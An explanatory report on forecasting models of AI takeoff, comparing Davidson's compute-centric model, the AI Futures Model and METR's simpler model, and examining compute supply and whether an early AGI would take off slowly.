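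In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. METR published its assessment six weeks later. One doubling is an acceleration but not a runaway process, and Cotra agrees that it takes ever more AI labour just to keep up a given pace.

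The test proposed by Cunningham and colleagues can be used to compare Naam's estimate with METR's result. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each point on the capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. According to dprkay, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's version of the index. If a point means the same on both versions, and AI made researchers ten times as productive over that year, productivity rose about 8% per point. The loop would then need to be about 1.8 times stronger, rather than five to ten times. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 8% gain would already be enough to sustain the loop.

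If r is 1, Naam's estimate can be right only if AI made researchers about 1.5 to 2.3 times as productive over the year. Respondents to METR's survey reported roughly that gain when they estimated the value of their work, but Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain.

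## Simulation models that combine compute, software and automation

The growth equations hold the stock of chips fixed, and the records of AI companies come from years in which every input grew at once. In practice, AI will probably take over research gradually while companies keep adding chips. Forecasters study that case with simulations that move forward in small time steps. At each step, they calculate how much of the research AI can do, how fast that improves software and chips, and how capable the next AI will be. Because forecasters are unsure of nearly every input, they run the simulation thousands of times with different values and report the spread of outcomes.

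### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, is an early example. It starts from a guess about how much compute it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median guess was 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run at the time used. Better algorithms reduce the requirement, so the model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the budget for the run's chips multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software.

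The model also requires an estimate of the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. The evidence was thin and came partly from GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of brain size with IQ gave about two orders of magnitude.

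The length of takeoff is then roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson calculated this several times, in more detail each time.

| Version | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Average yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 4 | 8 | 3-fold |
| Full model, no help from AI | 4 | 12 | 2-fold |
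| Full model, with help from AI | 4 | 5 | 6-fold |
| Median of all simulations | 3.3 | 2.9 | 14-fold |

Help from AI makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. If AI takes over half of research tasks, people can do twice as much of the other half. Davidson's best guess is that very abundant AI labour could make research as a whole up to eight times as fast.

The median of the simulations is lower still for two reasons. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied the AI of the time could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which removed many of the large gaps. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so AI may be doing much more than 20% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in general.

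Compute grows throughout the simulations. At first, developers can enlarge training runs quickly by using a bigger share of the world's AI chips for each one, until that share reaches a cap. Later growth depends on more spending and better chips, and AI speeds up chip design. In the median simulation, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.7 years five years before full automation. One year before, it doubles about every four months, and software efficiency doubles every two to three months. Software and chips therefore accelerate together in the model, so its median result is little evidence about an explosion on fixed chips. A shortage of compute for experiments can slow software progress in the model, but new chips keep easing it.

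Davidson's inputs turned out to be too cautious. Davidson started from the deliberately conservative assumption that software for training AGI would double in efficiency every two and a half years. Epoch AI's current best guess is a tenfold gain per year, or a doubling every three to four months. At that rate, software progress would cross the median gap in 3.3 years without any new chips or further acceleration. The AI Futures Project found that compute has also grown faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data move the model's median date for AGI from the 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

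Epoch AI's simulation, GATE, uses the same method for training requirements and also models how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. With its median inputs, the simulation reaches AGI in 2034. Neither GATE's developers nor Davidson intended their models to accurately describe what happens after AI has taken over all AI research.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

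The AI Futures Model focuses on that later period. In its first stage, AI becomes an Automated Coder, able to do all of a company's coding. The December 2025 version predicted when this would happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon trend to the length of task an Automated Coder could presumably handle. In the second stage, AI's research taste comes to match the best human researcher's, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

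The definitions include compute limits. To count as an Automated Coder, an AI must replace the company's coders while using no more than 5% of the company's compute. An AI that replaces the researchers can use no more than 1% to choose and interpret experiments. An AI that could do either job only by taking most of the chips away from experiments wouldn't qualify.

Experiment compute also limits how much coders can speed up research. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute with the constant-elasticity formula, using a median ρ of about −0.15, so there is a limit to how much even unlimited coding labour can raise the number of useful experiments. When the project added experiment compute to its forecasts, the median date for full automation of coding became about a year later.

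Research taste isn't subject to this ceiling. The model multiplies the number of experiments by the company's taste, so researchers with twice the taste learn twice as much from the same experiments. This assumption makes a software intelligence explosion possible in the model even though a shortage of compute limits the gains from coding labour. The model also limits taste, but those limits usually have little effect before superintelligence. If better taste soon stops making experiments much more informative, progress should be slower than the model predicts.

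### When taste alone is enough

The AI Futures Project asks what would happen after full automation if a company's chips and coding ability stayed fixed and only its AI's research taste improved. It calls the most explosive case a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of taste would take less time than the last. This would happen if taste improved faster than ideas got harder to find.

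In the median case, using Lifland's inputs, taste doesn't improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Software efficiency has to double about four times for taste to double once, and over those four doublings ideas get about 2.4 times harder to find. Progress therefore slows to 2/2.4, or about 83%, of its previous speed, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The next doubling of taste takes 20% longer, while each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the one before.

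The uncertainty around this median is large. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the last. Seventy per cent was roughly the central assumption in the model the project built for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. The newer estimate is lower mainly because the project changed how it estimated improvements in research taste. It assumed that AI would move through the range of human research taste about as quickly as it had moved through the human range on other measures.

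### Why growing compute makes very slow takeoffs rarer

The *AI 2027* model kept compute fixed after the automation of coding, which tended to produce extreme results. Superintelligence came very soon if doublings got faster, but could take decades if they got slower. The newer model gives less probability to both extremes, and a brief investigation by the project suggested that growing compute is the main reason.

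If each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last and the first takes a year, then on fixed chips the tenth takes more than five years and all ten take 26. If the company's chips instead grow 2.6-fold a year, effective compute doubles about every nine months even if software stops improving. In the median case, taste gains a quarter of a doubling each time effective compute doubles, so it doubles at least every three years or so. The new chips also allow more experiments. Progress can still slow down, but it can't come close to stopping while the company keeps adding chips at that rate.

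This protection weakens if the supply of chips grows more slowly. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland expected growth in both compute and human research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s, which is one reason his forecasts have long tails.

With Lifland's inputs, 26% of the December simulations went from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% did so in under three. His own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips. Like Davidson, he also thought companies could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. In the interview, he put the median time at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

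### The 2026 updates

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can use new algorithms. Earlier versions of its model applied each improvement immediately, as the basic growth model does. The change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, mostly by making very fast takeoffs less common.

New evidence about research taste had the opposite effect. A P-Zero Research evaluation indicated that AI taste was improving faster than the forecasters had assumed. Its preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research questions with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised the inputs for how fast taste improves and for the advantage of a top researcher over a median one. Halstead's first set of estimates was higher than Lifland's. Kokotajlo already assumed the fastest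 improvement and made no change.

These differences matter because the median case was close to the threshold. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation that uses each forecaster's values in the December formula and keeps everything else at Lifland's December medians. It ignores training time.

| Forecaster | Rate of improvement in taste | Top researcher compared with median | Each doubling of taste compared with the last |
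|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the change | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, after the change | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

Three people who use the same model and largely the same evidence therefore disagree about whether progress on fixed chips would slow down or accelerate. The difference is small over the first few doublings, since a doubling that takes 7% longer is hard to distinguish from one that takes 8% less time. It becomes large only if the process continues for long enough.

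The forecasts for the Automated Coder moved more. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's forward by a similar amount. In August, the method Kokotajlo weighted most had a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031, according to figures quoted from the AI Futures Project. Halstead then gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. By November, the project's forecasters thought an AI able to replace all of a company's researchers was likely in 2027. Such an AI must also be able to replace the company's coders, so their medians for the Automated Coder can be no later than 2027. The dates from August onwards assume no deliberate slowdown of AI. Until then the project hadn't settled whether its dates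 allowed for one, so the earlier dates may not be strictly comparable.

Subtracting one median date from another gives the wrong length for takeoff. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. The time until the Automated Coder and the time from then until the more capable AI each have a small chance of being very long, and the medians of such skewed distributions don't add up to the median of the total.

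### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Kwa published an eight-parameter alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model was that one parameter, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

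The parameter has this much influence because its effect compounds with each doubling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take only ten times as long as the first, so AI would be able to handle tasks of any length within a few years. If the doubling time is constant, the forecast depends on how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do, and nobody knows whether that is a month or many years. In December, Kokotajlo found that switching to a constant doubling time pushed the forecast for the Automated Coder back by five years.

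Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so if f is 99% they can do a hundred times as much of each remaining task. Software then grows at the rate

g = [L/(1−f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) measure how much labour and compute help, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without ever reaching it.

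Kwa's model conservatively assumes that AI never fully replaces people, that abundant work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, and that superhuman research taste brings no separate benefit. It also assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute, which favours faster progress. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high.

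Most of that growth comes from new chips. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, for a total increase of about a thousandfold by 2035. With the exponents in the middle of their ranges, that increase alone raises research output more than a hundredfold. Automation and hiring together supply only the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 30.

With a fixed stock of chips, software progress in the same model slows down even with the most favourable inputs in Kwa's ranges, so there is no explosion. Each doubling of software efficiency adds at most 0.23 of a doubling to research effort, while ideas get at least 0.3 of a doubling harder to find. This result depends on the low weight given to labour, at most 0.35. With the 0.55 used in Kwa's later rule of thumb, the most favourable combinations would accelerate. The model's forecast for 2035 is therefore no evidence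 that AI can overcome a compute shortage, but it does show how much could change even if AI can't.

The weight on labour hardly affects the date of 99% automation, because labour and compute both grow quickly in the simulations. The date depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much additional effective compute it takes to automate further tasks.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project responded to the weakness of time horizons by adding two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their coders. In the simplest version of the second method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which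 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

This method is also sensitive to its inputs. If AI already made coders four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, the same calculation would give 13 months. If the factor were 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as close to the lowest possible value, it would give nearly four years. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledged that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

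### Measurements and guesses

The models rest on a few measurements, including past growth in compute, AI companies' revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons for tasks that take people up to about a day. Researchers have partly measured the current speed-up from AI, but surveys and controlled trials give different results. Estimates of software efficiency differ severalfold, even for past years.

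The inputs that determine what happens after coding is automated are mostly guesses. Lifland considers how quickly AI's research taste improves the most important input for a fast explosion, and he said in the AXRP interview that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. The P-Zero evaluation was a start, but it covered questions with checkable answers, and it may take months to learn whether a company's most important research decisions were right.

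Kwa describes the inputs to METR's model as "basically educated guesses", taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. The models therefore share assumptions as well as data, so their agreement on dates is weaker support than it appears. Kokotajlo trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on timelines. He also thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better parameter values.

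### Automated chip production and other omissions

The largest omission in the newer models is AI's effect on the supply of chips. Both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model take the growth of compute as given, so AI never designs better chips, increases a factory's output or builds new factories, however capable it becomes. Davidson's older model includes automated chip research and a growing economy, but it ignores many of the delays in putting AI to work.

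Leaving out chip production matters most when software progress stalls for lack of compute. In the AI Futures Model, a company in that position waits for chips to arrive at the usual rate. A real company would have millions of capable AI workers it could use in the chip industry. Halstead thinks including this would make it quite unlikely that the step from Automated Coder to AI better than top experts would take more than five years. To adjust for it, he gave equal chances to a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. These numbers are also guesses, and how fast robots and factories could multiply remains an open question.

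Halstead also adjusted for delays that the AI Futures Project doesn't model, since real AI research has many more sequential steps. In a quarter of the simulations, he required the same period to last at least six months.

The AI Futures Model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and Davidson's model doesn't include data. If AI can generate good data for the skills it lacks, data could be less of an obstacle than compute. Otherwise, companies might have to collect data from the real world, a process that neither chips nor AI researchers could speed up much. Lifland guessed that including data would delay the Automated Coder a little.

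## How much compute an early or a late AGI would have

An AGI that arrived in 2028 would have fewer chips than one that arrived in 2033. The difference depends on how fast the chip supply grows in between, and that growth is likely to slow within a few years. Whether the difference matters depends on how much compute each AGI needs.

### The world's AI compute

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

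According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Perhaps only 16 million of these were running, because data centres need time to install new chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the chips in operation. Its compute had grown about fourfold a year since the end of 2023, when it had 100,000 H100-equivalents.

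Google DeepMind may have had about as much as OpenAI, though Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. Anthropic probably had a little over a million. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Few of these chips were probably idle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

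Supply is still growing quickly, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

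If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total sold will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected 100 million by the end of 2027.

### Limits from chips, power and money

A single company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. In 2025, the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor together were tighter limits than the company's output of processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Production can still jump when a new design arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

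Power is growing more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that each watt supports a little over 40% more compute every year. At that rate, if the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, or 98-fold in total, AI would need about 16 times as much power as it uses now, which is already about as much as New York state uses.

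Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Its test case is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since supplied nearly all of that amount. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the construction, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders also lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

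Spending could become a constraint on compute growth by the end of the decade. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. For the total computing power of chips sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to nearly double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2030. Fourfold annual growth would take almost $30 trillion in 2030, or roughly a quarter of world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

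The leading companies have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% after five years. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three years, or by the end of 2028 if they started at the end of 2025. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than chip production. METR's model also has compute growth slowing from 2029.

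### How many copies the chips could run

Suppose compute triples every year. An AGI that arrives five years later than another would have 3^5, or 243, times as much compute. But it might have arrived late because AGI needs much larger models or much longer reasoning. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute as a copy of the earlier AGI, the same share of the world's chips would run only about 2.4 times as many copies.

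The result depends heavily on the growth rate, as the table shows. The flat-spending row assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold a year until spending levels off, and that a dollar then buys 30% more compute each year.

| Growth in compute | Compute after five years | Copies, if each needs 100 times as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 8 times | 0.08 times |
| 2-fold a year | 32 times | 0.3 times |
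| 2.5-fold, the current growth in chip sales | 98 times | 1.0 times |
| 3-fold, the growth of the total in 2025 | 243 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.3-fold, the average since 2022 | 391 times | 3.9 times |
| 4-fold, OpenAI's recent growth | 1,024 times | 10 times |

The 3.3-fold average comes from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At the current rate of 2.5-fold, the late AGI would have no more copies than the early one, and if spending levelled off, the late AGI would have about a twelfth as many. A company that already uses a tenth of the world's chips can't keep up the fourfold rate for five years, because it would need more chips than exist.

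The factor of 100 is only illustrative, and it matters as much as the growth rate. If each copy needed ten times as much compute, current growth would give the late AGI about ten times as many copies. The share of chips could also change. A company that used 12% of the world's compute in the early case and 60% in the late one would have five times as many copies as the table shows.

Counting operations may also understate how many copies future chips can run, because running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing at that rate for five years, the late AGI would have about 21 times as many copies as the early one, even if each copy needed 100 times as much compute. But one year of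 data is a weak basis for a five-year projection, and chip designers may already have made the easiest improvements.

Even without more copies, a late AGI could have an advantage because it would also have more compute for experiments, 98 times as much at current growth rates. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, where labour and experiments count equally, research would be about four times as fast with the same number of AI researchers. But this advantage also disappears if a useful experiment needs 100 times as much compute, as it might if researchers must test ideas in models close to full size.

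### The argument that an early AGI would take off slowly

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path combined short timelines with a slow takeoff. One reason was that an early AGI would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". He also thought AI developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon.

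Hadshar and Lintz reconstructed the argument in more detail the same year, though neither fully accepted it. They thought it plausible that the compute overhang was smaller at the time than it would be later. Better chips or a surge of investment might suddenly increase the supply of compute, and a ban on large training runs would let unused chips accumulate. Coordination would be easier early on because there were only a few leading companies, all Western and most openly concerned about the risks. AI's need for compute also made it obvious who was building it.

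The reconstructed argument ends with the claim that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers could study very powerful systems directly and governments could respond to dangers they had seen. A leading company might therefore be right to use all the compute it could get, even if that brought AGI sooner, because the takeoff would be more gradual.

The argument about compute depends on what delays AGI. A halt to AI research would build up a stock of unused chips only if factories kept making them. If AGI came late only because it was hard to build, developers would have used each year's chips as they arrived. The first AGI would then have no stock of idle chips to draw on, though it would still have far more compute than an early one.

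The growth model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much this compute could matter. Suppose a late AGI has 98 times as much compute as an early one and needs no more per copy or per experiment. With Davidson and Houlden's median λ of 0.6, software progress would start about 16 times as fast. But people would have spent five more years finding the easier improvements. If software efficiency had tripled in each of those years, their median β of 0.25 would make further progress about four times as hard, so it would start only about four times as fast. If each copy also needed 100 times as much compute, software progress would start at about the same speed with either AGI.

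Altman's argument also fits poorly with his later plans. According to 2024 news reports, Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories. More factories might bring AGI sooner, but they would also increase the compute available when it arrived.

### Kokotajlo's argument about inefficient methods

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo says he suspects that a late AGI would take off extremely fast. His suspicion depends on compute having accumulated by then and on the first AGI methods being inefficient. Inefficiency would limit the number of copies at first but leave a lot of room for improvement.

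In the example with 2.5-fold growth, the late AGI has about as many copies as the early one because each needs 100 times as much compute. Suppose its AI researchers then discover how to run an equally capable copy on a hundredth of the compute. The late AGI could then run 98 times as many copies as the early AGI started with, without any new chips. The large amount of compute each copy needs at first may therefore only delay the late AGI's advantage.

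This works only if the high compute requirement comes from inefficient methods. If AGI really needs that much computation, no version will run on less. An early AGI could also be inefficient and would then make the same hundredfold gain, but it would have far fewer chips to apply it to.

### Room to expand after an early AGI

An early AGI could get more compute than it started with. Its developer would probably use only a small share of the world's chips and could try to get the rest. Companies have already made deals to use each other's chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

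If a company with 15% of the world's compute builds AGI and raises its share to 60% within a year, while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, its compute would rise tenfold. Suppose another company builds AGI after five years of flat spending, when it already has 60% of the world's compute. The world's total would then be growing about 36% a year, so even if the company acquired all the rest within a year, its compute would only a little more than double. On this view, the early company has the larger overhang, even though no chips are idle.

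Renting another 45% of the chips projected for the end of 2027 would cost about $1 trillion a year at the price OpenAI paid in 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, when it had about a million H100-equivalents on average. Suddenly renting so many chips would also push up prices, which had already risen about 30% in 2026.

The owners of AI compute might refuse to sell it, since five technology companies own 71% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI, and they include Google and Meta, which have their own AI laboratories. But most of the chips are in the United States, so the American government could direct them to a single project. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of compute delivered since 2022 at 72%.

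The room to expand therefore weakens Altman's argument but doesn't overturn it. A tenfold increase in compute within a year would be an enormous change for a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion. It is slightly more than the eightfold increase that five years of flat spending would bring, but much less than the 98-fold increase from five more years of current growth.

### Compute that arrives during takeoff

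How quickly compute grows during takeoff can matter more than how much there is at the start. This is clearest when r is below 1, so that software progress would slow down on fixed chips. In the basic growth model, new chips raise the speed of progress while harder ideas reduce it. The two effects balance when

λ × (growth rate of compute) = (β − λ) × (growth rate of software)

If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is 0.8, and software eventually doubles four times for each doubling of compute. That means software doubles about every two and a quarter months if compute doubles every nine months, but only about every seven months if compute doubles every 27 months, as it would after five years of flat spending. The size of the original stock doesn't appear in the equation, so a late AGI with many chips could start faster and still end up progressing more slowly. But the effect of the original stock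 takes years to fade, so it matters a great deal in a short takeoff.

When r is above 1, both the stock and its growth matter. Take the earlier example, where r is 1.2 and the first doubling of software takes six months on fixed chips. Suppose spending keeps rising after an early AGI because investors can see what it does, but levels off for five years in a world without AGI. The table shows how long the full series of software doublings would take after each AGI arrives. Both cases start from the same level of software, so the table leaves out the ideas people would have used up during the delay.

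| AGI | Compute at arrival | Yearly growth afterwards | Length of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with no new chips | 1 | None | 7.5 years |
| Early, with rising spending | 1 | 2.5-fold | 3.0 years |
| Five years later | 8 | 1.36-fold | 1.8 years |
| Five years later, with copies that need three times as much compute | 8 | 1.36-fold | 3.1 years |

As Altman's argument implies, the late AGI has a shorter takeoff than the early one if it needs no more compute per copy. But the difference in takeoff length is much smaller than you would expect from the difference in compute, and it disappears if each copy of the late AGI needs three times as much compute as a copy of the early one.

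The early AGI also arrives five years sooner. It starts with fewer chips than the late AGI would, but if its arrival doesn't reduce investment, then on any later date it has at least as many chips as the world would have had without it. In this example, an AGI that arrived in 2028 would finish its slower takeoff in 2031, two years before the late one arrived.

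## What early arrival would reveal about the difficulty of AGI

An AGI that arrived early would have fewer chips available, but its early arrival would also be evidence about how hard AGI is to build. AGI arrives early mostly in worlds where it is easy to build, and if the steps beyond it are also easy, those worlds have faster explosions. Because of this selection effect, early arrival would be a reason to expect a fast explosion, even though it wouldn't cause one.

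Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it has a 40% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance of leading to a fast explosion. If it is hard, those chances are 10% and 20%. Before anyone knows the arrival date, the chance of a fast explosion is 35%. If AGI arrives by 2028, the chance that it was easy rises from 50% to 80%, but the chance of a fast explosion rises only to 44%. Early arrival can therefore be strong evidence that AGI was easy but weak evidence of a fast explosion, because an easy AGI doesn't guarantee one.

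### Davidson's test

Davidson tested how much the difficulty of AGI matters by lowering the median training requirement in his forecast from 10^36 operations to 10^31. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which accompanied his 2023 report, he wrote that the lower median would raise his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year from about 25% to 40%, and of one lasting less than three years from about 50% to 70%. As before, his definition of takeoff is the period from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

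These probabilities include Davidson's personal adjustments. The simulations in his report also measure takeoff in a second way, counting only the tasks in research on AI software and chips.

| Result | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Whole economy: fastest tenth of takeoffs | under 0.8 years | under 0.5 years |
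| Whole economy: median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Whole economy: slowest tenth | over 12.5 years | over 6.1 years |
| Research tasks: fastest tenth | under 1.6 years | under 1.7 years |
| Research tasks: median takeoff | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Research tasks: slowest tenth | over 14.6 years | over 9.1 years |

Research tasks matter more for an intelligence explosion than tasks in general. For research tasks, very long takeoffs are rarer if AGI is easier to develop, but very short ones are no more common. The results differ from those for tasks in general because AI may learn to do research before it can do most other work.

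Davidson plotted the length of each simulation's takeoff across the whole economy against its year of full automation. Early dates would go with short takeoffs even if difficulty had no effect on speed, because Davidson discarded simulations in which the AI of the time could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, so no takeoff could start before about 2022. A takeoff ending in AGI in 2030 could therefore last at most eight years, while one ending in 2060 could last nearly forty.

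Davidson also gives two reasons why an easier AGI should have a faster takeoff. One is that a low training requirement limits the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. He judged that 10^27 operations wouldn't be enough to train AI that can do 20% of tasks, so the gap could be as large as nine orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10^36, but at most four if it needs 10^31.

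The other reason is that developers could cross a small gap quickly by using more of the world's chips for a single training run. In 2023, Davidson estimated that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would be left by 2030. Such a takeoff doesn't require better algorithms and ends when the share can't rise further, so it is little evidence about what AI could achieve afterwards on a fixed stock of chips.

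Some of the link between difficulty and speed comes from correlations that Davidson put in by hand, which make low requirements more likely to occur with small gaps and fast growth in investment. The correlation with the gap is plausible because if AGI has to train on tasks that take months, it may need far more compute than an AI that does only the easiest 20% of work. But Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the number of very short and very long takeoffs.

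If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, however, earlier arrival goes with a slower takeoff. A wide gap means that AI useful for research appears long before AGI and helps to build it, so AGI arrives sooner but takeoff lasts longer. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter while keeping the same training requirement delays AGI by about three years. An early AGI is therefore evidence of a fast takeoff if it came early because the training requirement was low, but of a slow one if the reason was years of help from weaker AI.

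By late 2026, some of this can be estimated from AI's share of research instead of inferred from AGI's arrival date. Claude's share of Anthropic's research was 26% in August, which may roughly match the 20% at which Davidson's research measure of takeoff starts. If so, full automation by the end of 2027 would mean a takeoff of about a year and a half, faster than about 90% of his simulations. The comparison is loose because people still supervised Claude's work and Davidson's measure includes research on chips.

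### Early runs of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project examined the period after Davidson's measure ends by looking only at the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder. It does as much as a company's coding staff would if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies.

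The project then checked how quickly progress accelerated in those simulations after AI had taken over all AI research. In 35% of them, progress accelerated faster than the median in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Simulations with this faster acceleration were therefore about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. However, about two-thirds of the early simulations had slower acceleration or none.

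This comparison isolates the selection effect fairly well. The measure of acceleration counts only improvements in research taste, not new chips, so faster compute growth in the 2020s doesn't explain why the early simulations scored higher.

The project gives two causes for the link. First, some inputs affect progress both before and after the superhuman coder. For example, if ideas get harder to find only slowly, AI's help with research brings the coder sooner and also speeds up later progress. Second, the forecasters specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The 35% figure reflects both causes, but only the first follows from how the model works. Rerunning the simulations without the correlation would show how much of the link remains.

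The correlation is reasonable if coding and taste both depend on general ability. Halstead relied on the same idea in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where he took P-Zero's results on AI's research taste as a sign that full automation of coding was closer too.

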